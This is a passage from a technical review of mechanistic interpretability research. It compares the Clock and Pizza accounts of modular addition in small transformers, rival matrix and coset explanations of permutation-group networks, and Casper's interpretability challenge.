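To score the answers, the network still has to double the angle. The factor 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) can be negative, which reverses the vector, but doubling the angle turns this half-turn difference into a full turn. Each answer therefore corresponds to two opposite slices of the pizza.

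Doubling an angle takes a nonlinear step, but the network doesn't have to multiply a function of a by a function of b. For any angle t, |cos t| − |sin t| is within 0.17 of cos 2t. Subtracting the absolute values of the vector's two coordinates therefore gives roughly 2|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b)). Doing the same with axes turned by 45 degrees gives the matching sine. An MLP can produce absolute values easily, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Without the constant 2, the Pizza's score for c is

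|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)).

The Pizza's score is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1. For odd p the factor is never zero, so the right answer still has the highest score for every pair of inputs, but its lead is smaller because it is multiplied by the same factor.

### Pairs on opposite sides of the circle

For p = 113 and k = 1, the sums 28 + 28 and 56 + 0 both equal 56, and the Pizza's vector points at 89.2 degrees for both. For 28 + 28, the two points coincide and the vector has length 2. For 56 + 0, the points are almost opposite each other and nearly cancel, so the vector has length 0.028. The factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| is then about 0.014, which reduces the right answer's lead from 0.0015 to 0.00002. In the Clock, the lead is 0.0015 for both pairs.

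Other frequencies can cover this gap, because two numbers on opposite sides of the circle at one frequency are usually not opposite at another. At frequency 2, for instance, 56 and 0 are almost next to each other, and the factor is above 0.999. The table gives the factor for frequency 1 and for the five key frequencies of Nanda and colleagues' main network, as if that network were a Pizza:

| Frequency | a − b = 0 | a − b = 4 | a − b = 56 |
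|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.994 | 0.014 |
| 14 | 1 | 0.014 | 0.981 |
| 35 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.468 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.152 | 0.540 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.042 | 0.834 |
| 52 | 1 | 0.877 | 0.750 |

When the inputs differ by 56, all five key frequencies still contribute. When they differ by 4, frequencies 14 and 42 contribute almost nothing and frequency 41 very little. Most of the correct answer's score then comes from frequencies 35 and 52, which also give high scores to answers that are off by 13. If all five frequencies have equal strength, the correct answer leads the closest wrong answer by about 0.25 at this difference, compared with 2.41 for the Clock. A set of frequencies that works well for a Clock can therefore work poorly for a Pizza.

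### The role of attention

Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on 80 percent of the pairs modulo 59. One network had ordinary attention, like Nanda and colleagues' networks. In another, every head was fixed to give a and b the same weight. Constant attention can only add the two embeddings, so it can't form the products that the Clock needs.

"The Clock and the Pizza" studies one frequency at a time by keeping a single circle of the embedding and removing the rest. In the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99.2 to 99.3 percent of the variance in the logits, compared with 75.4 to 75.6 percent for the Clock formula. That network's accuracy with the strongest circle alone was 32.8 percent, and dropped to zero at particular values of a − b. In the network with ordinary attention, accuracy with one circle did not depend on a − b.

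The Clock formula explains 81 percent of the variance even in logits that follow the Pizza formula exactly, so the comparison between the formulas matters more here than either percentage. The average of |cos| is 2/π and the average of its square is 1/2, so the share is (2/π)² divided by 1/2, or 8/π², which matches the 81 percent that *Grokking Can Be Steered* reports for artificial logits.

To sort large numbers of networks automatically, Zhong and colleagues defined two diagnostics. The first, gradient symmetricity, measures whether a small change to the embedding of a affects the logit for output c in the same way as the same change to the embedding of b. It is the cosine similarity between the logit's gradients with respect to the two embeddings, averaged over 100 random choices of a, b and c. A Pizza network adds the embeddings, which treats them alike, so it should score close to 1.

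Distance irrelevance measures how much of the variation in the correct answer's logit does not depend on a − b. It is the average standard deviation of that logit among input pairs with the same difference, divided by its standard deviation over all pairs. A network that uses the Pizza algorithm should score close to 0.

| Diagnostic | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.994 | 0.334 |
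| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

Zhong and colleagues treat low distance irrelevance as the deciding evidence for a Pizza and high gradient symmetricity as evidence against a Clock. They typically find distance irrelevance below 0.4 for a Pizza and above 0.4 for a Clock.

Gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance both have limits as diagnostics. Constant attention makes the gradients nearly equal whatever the MLP does afterwards, so high gradient symmetricity in such a network is weak evidence about its algorithm. For an exact Clock, the cosine similarity between the gradients at one frequency is cos(w(a − b)), which averages to zero over all pairs. The network with ordinary attention scored 0.334, so it is not an exact Clock. Distance irrelevance is undefined for an exact Clock, because the correct answer's logit would be the same for every pair and both standard deviations would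 be zero. A value of 0.85 therefore describes variation that the Clock formula leaves out. Zhong and colleagues found such variation in their Clock network, whose logits unexpectedly depended on a + b.

### Mixtures and networks without circles

Zhong and colleagues then varied the attention rate, a number α from 0 to 1 that blends constant attention (α = 0) with ordinary attention (α = 1). Networks mostly became Pizzas at low rates and Clocks at high rates, with a fairly sharp change in between. In wider networks, the change came at a higher attention rate. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width makes the linear layers more capable but does little for attention, whose weights remain single numbers.

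The architecture alone doesn't determine the algorithm, however. After several attempts with ordinary attention and a width of 1,024 instead of the usual 128, Zhong and colleagues obtained a network with a gradient symmetricity of 0.995 and a distance irrelevance of 0.156, which makes it a Pizza by their definition. The algorithm can also change during training. In one run with ordinary attention, a pattern like the Pizza's appeared early and then faded. They also think some networks are hybrids, with some circles working as Clocks and others as Pizzas.

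These results cover only networks with circular embeddings. Such networks made up 34 percent of the one-layer transformers that reached full accuracy on unseen pairs. For transformers with two to four layers, the share was between 6 and 12 percent. In the other networks, the embeddings formed a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues left the study of those networks' algorithms for future work.

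The share of networks counted as circular depends on a strict test, though. It takes the four directions along which the embedding varies most and checks whether each is almost purely a single wave. If two frequencies are equally strong, these directions can mix their waves, and the network fails the test even though each frequency has a perfect circle. Some of the embeddings that failed look like Lissajous curves, the figures made by plotting waves of different frequencies against each other. So some of these networks may use ordinary waves, but we can't tell how many from the published percentages.

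### Why the spectrum of the weights is not enough

A Fourier spectrum shows how strong each frequency is in a table of weights, but not its phase. The difference between Clock and Pizza logits can be entirely in the phases.

The ReLU layer in the proof from *Probability-Signature Dynamics* is an example. Each neuron's input is cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂), and because φ₁ and φ₂ vary independently, the logits approach the Clock's. If instead φ₁ = φ₂ in every neuron, each neuron's input equals

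2 cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ),

and the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| reappears in the logits. The two layers have the same frequencies at the same strengths in all their weights. Yet at p = 113 and k = 1, the right answer's lead for 56 + 0 is about 72 times larger, relative to its lead for 28 + 28, in the layer with independent phases.

The same reasoning applies to the two-layer networks that He and colleagues studied. With squaring in place of ReLU, the formula for their logits simplifies to

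cos²(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b − c)).

The boost that these networks give to the answers 2a and 2b is therefore the Pizza's weakness for distant pairs in another form.

A Fourier analysis of the logits over both inputs could detect this, because a pure Clock has no waves in 2a − c or 2b − c. But the logits don't show where the network combines a and b, because the layer with independent phases has the same logits as the Clock without any attention to multiply them.

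### The MLP as numerical integration

Yip and colleagues worked out how the MLP of a Pizza network doubles the angle. They studied transformers with constant attention, trained on 80 percent of the pairs modulo 59. In their main network, nearly every neuron has one dominant frequency, shared by its input and output weights. Each neuron's output phase is almost exactly twice its input phase φ, and the phases are spread roughly evenly around the circle.

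These regularities make the sum over the neurons of one frequency an approximation to an integral. Apart from the factor that depends on a − b, the integral is

∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a + b − c)), with φ running from −π to π.

Each neuron contributes one rectangle to the area under the curve. The neuron's phase determines the rectangle's position and height, and the size of its weights determines the width. The doubled output phase doubles the angle. ReLU(cos t) consists of a constant, waves in cos t and cos 2t, and weaker waves of higher frequency. When the phases cover the whole circle, the weight cos(wc + 2φ) cancels all of these except cos 2t.

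The integral uses phases and strengths read from the weights to predict what the layer will compute, a step that Nanda and colleagues' fitted polynomials leave out. Unlike a list of polynomial coefficients, it also implies that the approximation should get worse if the phases leave large gaps on the circle.

In the main network, the sum over neurons differs from the integral by 3 to 5 percent, depending on the frequency. Yip and colleagues also proved an upper bound on this error, using a number of steps that grows with the number of neurons plus p, not with p². The bounds are 48 to 70 percent, more than ten times the actual errors. A bound below 100 percent is still informative, but the gap measures what the explanation leaves out. Errors in neighbouring rectangles partly cancel, and Yip and colleagues say they don't know how to account for this efficiently.

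The account holds for most of the 151 networks they trained. In 100 of them, the input and output frequencies matched in every neuron, and another 27 had fewer than ten mismatched neurons out of 512. Within the 100 networks, they examined 358 groups of neurons that share a frequency, and in 82 percent of them all the errors were below 10 percent.

### A Pizza network with Clock logits

The Clock formula explains 98 percent of the variance in the logits of Yip and colleagues' main network, compared with 86 percent for the Pizza formula, even though the network's attention can't multiply. Choosing the formula with the better fit would therefore identify the wrong algorithm.

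The explanation is a second, weaker wave in most of the neurons. A neuron with frequency k usually also responds to frequency 2k, with a phase of about 2φ + π. At frequency 2k, adding the embeddings gives a vector that is already at the full angle w(a + b), so the network doesn't need to double it. Because of the extra half turn in the phase, the second wave adds a multiple of

−cos(w(a − b)) cos(w(a + b − c))

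to the logits. When a and b are opposite each other at frequency k, cos(w(a − b)) is close to −1, so this term favours the right answer exactly where the Pizza is weakest. When a = b it counts against the right answer, but there the Pizza has plenty of lead to spare. The term also lowers the scores of 2a and 2b, which the Pizza by itself makes too high.

To check this, Yip and colleagues split ReLU(x) into |x|/2 and x/2. The fits were reversed for the part of the logits that comes from |x|/2, where the Pizza formula explained 99 percent and the Clock formula 85 percent. The angle doubling in this network follows the Pizza, but the rest of the MLP's output makes the total look like a Clock.

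Zhong and colleagues had already seen these extra circles in the embedding and called them accompanying pizzas. In their network, the three main circles reached 99.7 percent accuracy on their own, while the three accompanying circles reached only 16.7 percent. Measuring only accuracy in an ablation would make the accompanying circles seem unimportant, even though in Yip and colleagues' network the second waves change which formula fits the logits best.

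### One abstract algorithm?

McCracken and colleagues argue that Clocks, Pizzas and MLPs without attention are all versions of one abstract algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. With the ordinary theorem, you can identify a number by its remainders when divided by smaller numbers that share no common factors. Among the numbers from 0 to 90, only 10 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to an evenly spaced set (a coset), and 10 is the only number in both sets.

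A prime modulus has no factors to use in this way, so McCracken and colleagues replace these sets with approximate cosets, which are numbers close together on the circle of one frequency. For p = 113 and the answer 7, the numbers nearest to 7 are 104, 112, 15 and 23 at frequency 14, and 36, 78, 49 and 91 at frequency 35. Each frequency gives higher scores to 7 and its four neighbours, and only 7 is in both groups. The abstract algorithm picks a few frequencies, gives higher scores to the approximate coset around the answer at each one, and adds up the scores.

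The evidence comes from MLPs and transformers with one to four layers, trained on many moduli and with many training settings. In the first layer of every architecture, the input to most neurons is close to the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b of the same frequency. Replacing the neurons in every layer of the MLPs with such sums did not reduce accuracy, but the later layers of transformers also needed waves in a + b. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. For the composite modulus 66, networks of every architecture tended to learn frequencies that correspond to exact cosets.

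This is good evidence that the networks share building blocks, but almost any procedure built from a few waves would fit the abstract algorithm, though a memorised table would not. McCracken and colleagues prove that neurons of this form are active only on approximate cosets. The proof applies to any neuron whose input is a wave, because the numbers where a wave is positive are always neighbours on its circle.

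The first-layer result of McCracken and colleagues is also consistent with the polynomials of Nanda and colleagues. McCracken's group fitted the inputs to ReLU and Nanda's group fitted its outputs, and applying ReLU to a sum of two waves creates products of waves.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) disagree more directly with Zhong and colleagues in a follow-up study, *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They grouped each network's neurons by frequency and examined the shape formed by the inputs to each group over all pairs (a, b). The pairs would lie on a circle if attention had already multiplied the embeddings, as in the Clock, and would fill a disc if it had added them, as in the Pizza. They found a disc with both constant and ordinary attention, and two dimensions explained more than 99 percent of the variance. The networks they examined this way included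 a Clock and a Pizza that Zhong and colleagues had trained and published. After comparing hundreds more networks, they concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

They did find a different shape in MLPs that receive the two embeddings side by side instead of added together. In these networks, the pairs form a torus, the surface of a ring, which keeps the angles of a and b separate. The phases are therefore independent, and the networks respond about equally strongly to all pairs. This may also explain why Zhong and colleagues measured very high distance irrelevance in MLPs of this kind, even though these MLPs have no attention to form products.

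The disc seriously challenges the usual reading of Zhong and colleagues' Clock networks, but it doesn't settle the question for Nanda and colleagues' main network. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained on 90 percent of the pairs modulo 59, with 1,024 neurons. Nanda and colleagues trained on 30 percent modulo 113, with 512 neurons, and found attention weights that do form products. The two diagnostics also measure something different from what the disc describes. Gradient symmetricity depends on how the network responds to small changes in the embeddings that no actual input produces, whereas the disc describes only actual inputs, so a network could have a disc and still have asymmetric gradients.

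### When two algorithms count as the same

Part of this dispute is about words. McCracken and colleagues accept that Clock and Pizza circuits may compute the waves very differently, but they compare their abstract algorithm to a search method that stays the same when programmers write it with different data structures. They place their claim at the most abstract of neuroscientist David Marr's three levels, which concerns what problem a system solves. Zhong and colleagues see two algorithms at the next level, which concerns how the system solves it.

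Computer scientists have not found a general rule for deciding such cases. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that no precise rule can capture the ordinary idea of "the same algorithm". For example, Euclid found the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeated subtraction, while modern textbooks use division. Most mathematicians call both versions Euclid's algorithm, even though the two versions take different steps and run at different speeds. Yanofsky likewise writes in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* that whether two programs are essentially the same is a subjective decision.

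Blass and colleagues add that a series of small changes can turn one algorithm into a clearly different one, with no obvious point at which the switch happens. The attention rate creates a similar problem for Clocks and Pizzas. Zhong and colleagues describe 0.4 as the usual dividing line for distance irrelevance but used 0.6 to separate the two types, so the label of a network that scored 0.5 would depend on the threshold. A later paper with the same title, *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025), suggests measuring a distance between programs that compute the same function, which would suit these intermediate networks better than a yes-or-no answer.

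Blass and colleagues argue that whether two algorithms are the same depends on the purpose of the comparison. A benchmark for interpretability methods should reward descriptions that correctly predict what a network does, including when researchers intervene on it. By that standard, Clock and Pizza are different. Reversing the sign of the vector at one frequency just before the MLP leaves the scores of an ideal Pizza unchanged, because the vector and its opposite have the same doubled angle. In an ideal Clock that has already multiplied the embeddings, the same intervention shifts the angle by half a turn, so the answers that scored highest at this frequency now score lowest. A benchmark that used the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem as its correct answer would give both networks the same label, so it couldn't test whether a method had predicted this difference.

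### What a reference circuit must specify

The description of a reference circuit therefore has to cover how the network combines a and b at each key frequency, and in which layer. It needs the neurons' phases and frequencies, and the predicted logits for every pair, so that any dependence on a − b is visible. It should include weaker waves that change the result, even if the network stays accurate without them. If different frequencies work in different ways, each needs its own description. For a network between the two types, the measured values of the diagnostics are more useful than a forced label.

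Yip and colleagues' main network has key frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. A reference circuit with these four frequencies and the Clock formula would fit the logits closely, but it would include a multiplication that the network's constant attention cannot perform. In a correct reference circuit, attention adds the embeddings, the MLP doubles the angles, and weaker waves at frequencies 24, 23, 17 and 15 (twice the key frequencies, modulo 59) compensate for the input pairs that the Pizza algorithm handles badly.

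## Permutation groups: rival explanations of similar networks

A similar dispute concerns networks that combine permutations, which are reorderings of a fixed set of objects. Two teams trained the same small architecture on the same task and could inspect every weight, but they described different algorithms. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded that the networks multiply matrices. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) rejected that explanation and described circuits that sort permutations into sets.

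### From waves to matrices

Three objects A, B and C can be arranged in six ways. If we swap the first two places and then the last two, ABC becomes BAC and then BCA. If we make the same swaps in the opposite order, ABC becomes ACB and then CAB. The order of the swaps therefore matters, which it never does in modular addition.

Any two permutations, or reorderings, of a set of objects combine into another, and every permutation can be undone. A collection of operations with these properties is a group. The 120 permutations of five objects form the group S₅, and the 720 permutations of six objects form S₆. Addition modulo p is also a group, in which each number shifts the others around the circle. In the permutation task, the network receives two permutations a and b and must output the product ab, which means applying b first and then a. For S₅ there are 14,400 input pairs.

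Waves work for modular addition because each number can act as a rotation. Permutations require more general movements. If we put A, B and C at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each of their six reorderings corresponds to a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which a 2×2 matrix can describe. Multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix for the combined reordering. An assignment of matrices with this property is called a representation, and it is irreducible if it does not split into smaller ones.

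The group of reorderings of three objects has two other irreducible representations, each of which assigns a single number to every reordering. The trivial representation is always 1, and the sign is 1 for a reordering made of an even number of swaps and −1 for an odd number. The entries of the three representations give 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 functions, and any function of the six reorderings is a weighted sum of them. The Fourier basis plays the same role for functions of remainders. In modular addition, the matrix for frequency k is a rotation whose entries are cos(w_k x) and ±sin(w_k x).

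S₅ has seven irreducible representations. The two that matter most here are the sign representation and the standard representation. The standard representation uses 4×4 matrices to permute the five corners of a regular simplex in four dimensions, just as the symmetries of an equilateral triangle permute its three corners.

### The matrix account

Chughtai and colleagues propose an algorithm in which the embeddings store the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) of a representation ρ, and the hidden layer multiplies them to get ρ(ab). The score for an answer c is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c. If c is the right answer, this product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For the triangle, the identity has trace 2, the reflections have trace 0 and the rotations by a third of a turn have trace −1.

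For modular addition the trace is 2 cos(w_k(a + b − c)), so Fourier multiplication is a special case of this algorithm.

Their main network learned S₅. It has 128 hidden neurons, no attention, and separate embeddings for a and b because order matters. Chughtai and colleagues collected much the same kinds of evidence as Nanda and colleagues had for modular addition:

- The sign and standard representations account for practically all the variance in both embeddings and 94 percent in the unembedding.
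- The traces of these two representations explain 84.8 percent of the variance in the logits.
- The neurons fall into separate groups, with 119 for the standard representation, 7 for the sign and 2 that are always off.
- Removing the part of the neurons' activity that matches ρ(ab) in the standard representation raised the loss from 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, worse than guessing. Removing the parts that depend on a alone or on b alone did not change it.
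- Replacing the neurons with exact entries of ρ(ab) cut the loss by 70 percent.

The part that matches ρ(ab) makes up only 11 percent of the variance in the standard neurons. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that the unexplained 12 percent is a by-product of multiplying with a single ReLU layer.

Chughtai and colleagues then trained 50 networks on S₅ with different random seeds. The networks most often used two representations, typically the sign and the standard, but some used more. Some learned 5×5 representations, although the researchers had expected the networks to tend toward smaller matrices, and none learned the 6×6 representation. The networks also learned the standard representation far more often than the standard-sign, another 4×4 representation, even though the standard-sign gives better performance for the same total weight size.

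They trained more networks on seven groups, with four seeds for each group and architecture, and concluded that all their networks use the same algorithm with different representations. The evidence is stronger for S₅ than for some of the other groups. Keeping only the terms that the algorithm uses lowered the average loss of the S₅ networks, but raised that of transformers trained on addition modulo 118 from 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.255. One bad run out of four could account for most of that increase, but the result does not support the claim that the remaining terms are just noise.

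### The coset account

A subgroup is a part of a group that is a group in its own right. In the example with three objects, the two reorderings that leave A in first place, ABC and ACB, form a subgroup. Combining both members of a subgroup with the same further reordering gives a coset. On one side, the cosets sort the six orders by which object comes first:

{ABC, ACB}, {BAC, BCA}, {CAB, CBA}.

Combining on the other side sorts them by where A ends up:

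{ABC, ACB}, {BAC, CAB}, {BCA, CBA}.

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆. When they plotted one neuron's input from each permutation, they saw a few distinct values, one for each coset of a subgroup. They searched all 156 subgroups of S₅ and all 1,455 of S₆ and found a similar pattern in over 99 percent of neurons.

For example, suppose such a neuron has to detect whether ab moves the object in place 1 to place 5. The permutation b moves this object to some place m, and a moves the object in some place n to place 5. The product ab moves the object from place 1 to place 5 only if m = n. All permutations b with the same m form a coset, and so do all permutations a with the same n.

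In an example from Stander and colleagues, the input from a is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on n. The input from b is the negative of the value for m, so the two cancel exactly when m = n. ReLU passes half of the other cases, and a partner neuron with opposite signs covers the rest. When either neuron is active, the object cannot end up in place 5, so the output weights lower the score of every answer that puts it there. With neurons for all 25 combinations of starting and final place, the right answer is the only one whose score is never lowered.

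The networks also used other subgroups, and each had at least two neurons for the sign.

Stander and colleagues tested the circuit by removing neurons whose inputs were not constant enough on any set of cosets. A loose threshold left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks, but it removed less than 1 percent of the neurons, so this result is weak evidence. A strict threshold removed 24 of the 128 neurons in the median network, and at least three quarters of the networks still had perfect accuracy.

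### What each account predicts

Stander and colleagues argue that most of the evidence for the matrix account fits the coset account equally well. The logits are the clearest case. Under the coset account, the network in effect counts the cosets that ab and c share, which for the cosets in the example above is the number of objects that ab and c send to the same place. The trace in the standard representation is always one less than this number. A network that counted perfectly would therefore have the same logits as one that multiplied matrices, apart from a constant that does not affect the prediction.

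| Observation in the S₅ networks | Matrix account | Coset account |
|---|---|---|
| Each neuron's weights belong to one representation | Predicted | Partly explained |
| The logits follow the trace | Predicted | Predicted for the standard representation |
| A neuron's input has one value per coset | Not predicted | Predicted |
| Neurons for the same coset have similar output weights | Not predicted | Predicted |
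| The loss falls when the absolute value replaces ReLU | Not predicted | Predicted |

On the fourth observation, Stander and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.81 between the output weights of neurons for the same coset. The correlation was about zero for neurons that share only a family of related subgroups, and often a representation. They also report finding no matrix multiplication or stored matrices in their networks, except for the sign.

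The coset account is also incomplete. A function that is constant on cosets usually mixes several representations, and Stander and colleagues say they cannot explain why each of their neurons always ends up with only one. In the example, the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 add up to zero, which is exactly the condition for belonging to the standard representation alone. The circuit would work just as well if all five values were 1 higher and the inputs from b were 1 lower. Weight decay may explain the zero sum, since shifting the values to add up to zero makes the total of their squares as small as possible.

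### An account that combines the two

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained networks on the same task and found a more specific structure that produces both patterns. In the standard representation, the matrices of S₅ move points in a four-dimensional space. Five evenly spaced points in this space only trade places with each other, like the corners of the triangle for three objects. A neuron's input from a permutation is the position of one of these points along a fixed direction d after the permutation moves it.

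The point can be in only five places, so the input takes at most five values, one per coset. The input is also a weighted sum of matrix entries from a single representation. Wu and colleagues also prove that, conversely, any function that is constant on cosets and belongs to one irreducible representation must have this form. Both earlier teams had therefore found real properties of single neurons.

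What they lacked was an account of how the neurons fit together. In Wu and colleagues' description, the score for c is

−Σ (uᵀρ(c)v) ReLU(uᵀρ(a)d − dᵀρ(b)v),

where the sum runs over all 25 pairs of points u and v. Each pair has its own neuron or group of neurons, and all pairs use the same direction d. Because the points only trade places, the sum depends only on the permutation a⁻¹cb⁻¹. The right answer therefore has the same lead for every pair of inputs. No step first multiplies ρ(a) by ρ(b).

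The description also explains why the networks learn the standard representation more often than the standard-sign, though both use 4×4 matrices. The smallest set of points that the representation permutes has 5 members for the standard and 10 for the standard-sign, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the standard and 100 for the standard-sign. According to Wu and colleagues, the size of this set also predicts how often networks learned the other representations, while the size of the matrices does not.

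Under Wu and colleagues' formula, if the five points have positions 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 along d, the logit of an answer that differs from the right one by a single swap is 2 to 8 lower, depending on which objects are swapped. The trace formula gives all ten such answers the same score. In this example, the trace would explain only about 53 percent of the variance in the logits, but replacing the logits with their best fit to the trace would raise the right answer's smallest lead from 2 to 4. When Chughtai and colleagues kept only the part of the logits that follows the traces, the loss fell by 70 percent. They may therefore have removed part of the mechanism along with the noise.

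### Interventions that gave the same result for a different algorithm

Stander and colleagues were most confident in their interventions, and wrote that these had convinced them they understood the mechanism. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on 128 networks trained on addition modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are itself and the one containing only zero, so these networks cannot use the coset circuit.

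| Intervention | Accuracy on S₅ | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the embeddings of a and b | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one embedding | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with an average of 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

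Every intervention had an effect in the same direction. Swapping the embeddings ruined accuracy even on addition, where a + b equals b + a, because the later weights fit each embedding separately. The interventions' success is only weak evidence for the coset account, though their failure could have counted against it.

Replacing ReLU with the absolute value cut the loss on S₅ from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, which had seemed to support the coset explanation. Wu and colleagues explain the drop without cosets. Only the |x|/2 part of ReLU affects the answer, as in He and colleagues' networks for modular addition. Using |x| alone doubles that part and so doubles the correct answer's lead over every other answer, which makes a small loss much smaller.

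### Proofs that worked for about half the networks

Wu and colleagues also turned their explanation into compact proofs, which use an explanation to guarantee a network's accuracy with less computation than running the network on every input. In a test on 100 networks trained on S₅, the proofs guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of them. The proofs took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every input.

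The guarantee was zero for about half the networks. Many of these did not fit the explanation. In some, the direction d differed between neurons, and these networks also had higher losses and larger weights. Others lacked neurons for some pairs of points. The guarantee averaged 91.7 percent in the 55 networks with neither problem.

A proof based on cosets alone guaranteed nothing for any network. The coset account could still be correct. It doesn't specify how far apart a neuron's values should be or exactly what the output weights are, so the proof had to assume the worst about both. Wu and colleagues add that some of the choices they made in turning the informal explanation into a proof may have been too pessimistic. They could not get a useful guarantee from the matrix account either, because it leaves the ReLU step as a black box.

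The compact proofs distinguished between networks that had looked alike in the earlier tests. All the networks that Wu and colleagues examined, including those for which the proof failed, had neurons that each belonged to a single representation and were constant on cosets. This makes it unlikely that the original dispute arose because the two teams had trained different kinds of network.

### Where this leaves the dispute

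Wu and colleagues' formula describes in detail how about half of the S₅ networks they trained work. Much of the remaining disagreement about those networks is over whether to describe them in terms of matrices or cosets, since the formula contains both. It is still unclear what algorithm the other networks use. Wu and colleagues speculate that networks with missing pairs approximate the full sum by numerical integration, as Yip and colleagues found in modular addition.

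Later work has not settled on the combined account. McCracken and colleagues write that Stander and colleagues refuted the claim that matrix multiplication is universal, and they see their own approximate cosets as a generalisation that connects modular addition to permutations. But their experiments are on modular addition, and they offer the extension to other groups as a conjecture for others to test.

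A benchmark built from S₅ networks in 2023 would probably have used the matrix account as its reference circuit, since that account had good scores for variance explained and successful ablations. A method that reported cosets would have been marked wrong for a correct finding, as would a method that reported representations if the benchmark had used the coset account. To avoid this, a reference circuit should keep the measured properties of the weights separate from the algorithm that researchers infer from them. Before using an intervention as evidence for that algorithm, researchers should also try it on a network that can't be using the algorithm, as Wu and colleagues did with addition modulo 53.

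Benchmark designers could also use compact proofs to choose which networks to include. The 45 networks with a guarantee of at least 95 percent would have a much better supported reference circuit than the other 55, but a method could score well on those 45 and still fail on the rest.

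## A transformer that did not learn its labelling rule

The rival explanations in the last two sections all describe ways of computing the rule behind the training labels, but a network can also do well on a task without computing that rule. The clearest example comes from a challenge that Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, set in February 2023. He trained a transformer on labels from a secret program and asked others to recover the program from the network.

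### Casper's objection and his challenge

Casper objected that interpretability researchers pick problems that are too easy. If a task has a simple solution, a researcher can guess the mechanism before looking at the network, but people mostly use neural networks for problems that nobody knows how to program. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper called such work "streetlight interpretability", after the joke about someone who looks for lost keys under a lamp because the light is better there. He still thought that Nanda and colleagues had left little room for doubt about how their modular addition networks worked.

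Casper therefore published two networks whose tasks the solvers could not choose. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both, the second with some reservations. The first was a small image network that sorted handwritten digits into two classes. They found that it labelled images 1 if they were very similar or very dissimilar to one particular picture of a "1", and 0 otherwise. Casper's program measured similarity by adding up the differences between pixels, while Heimersheim and Hobbhahn multiplied the pixels together. If the reference picture is purely black and white, the two measures rank images in the same order, so this network had learned something very close to its rule.

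The second network was a one-layer transformer with eight attention heads and 1,024 neurons. Its input was a pair of numbers x and y from 0 to 112, and its answer was 0 or 1. Casper trained it on half of the 12,769 pairs, and published pictures of the correct labels and the network's labels. The program, which he revealed after the challenge, has these steps:

1. Start with z = 0.
2. If x² < 200√y, add 3 to z.
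3. If y² < 600√x, subtract 2.
4. Calculate x^1.5, drop the decimals and divide by 8. Add the remainder to z and subtract 5.
5. If y < 133 − x and z < −3, add 5.5.
6. The label is 0 if z is negative and 1 otherwise.

For each x, the labels form a row of 113 zeros and ones. No row switches more than twice, but neighbouring rows can be completely different, as these examples calculated from the program show:

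| x | Labels as y runs from 0 to 112 |
|---|---|
| 40 | 0 up to 64, then 1 |
| 42 | 0 up to 62, 1 from 63 to 77, then 0 |
| 44 | 1 up to 63, 0 from 64 to 93, then 1 |
| 100 | 0 throughout |
| 101 | 1 throughout |

Nobody could recover every detail of this program from a network, even one that labels every input correctly. Replacing 5.5 with any other number from 5 up to but not including 6 changes none of the 12,769 labels. The remainder in step 4 depends only on x, so a network can store the remainder for each of the 113 values of x in its embedding without calculating a power or dividing by 8.

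### Two filters and an AND

The transformer labels 98.6 percent of all pairs correctly, which leaves about 180 errors. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn first froze each head's attention weights at their average over all pairs. With attention frozen, the network still labelled 92.7 percent of pairs correctly, so they mostly analysed this simpler version.

With frozen attention, the vector that enters the MLP is a constant plus one vector that depends only on x and another that depends only on y. Two directions in this 128-dimensional space contain most of the information about the label. Along each direction, x contributes one number and y another, and the network compares their sum with a threshold. Its answer is approximately

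1 if A₁(x) + A₂(y) > s and B₁(x) + B₂(y) > t, otherwise 0.

Here A₁, A₂, B₁ and B₂ are lists of 113 learned numbers, and s and t are the thresholds. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn call the two conditions filters and find that the MLP does little more than join them with an AND. The formula matches the labels of the frozen network on 97.9 percent of pairs and those of the full network on 91.5 percent.

They found no equations in the four lists, only broad trends, such as a tendency for larger y to favour the label 1 in one filter. They concluded that the network had memorised the shapes in the picture of the labels, compressing 12,769 labels into about 450 numbers.

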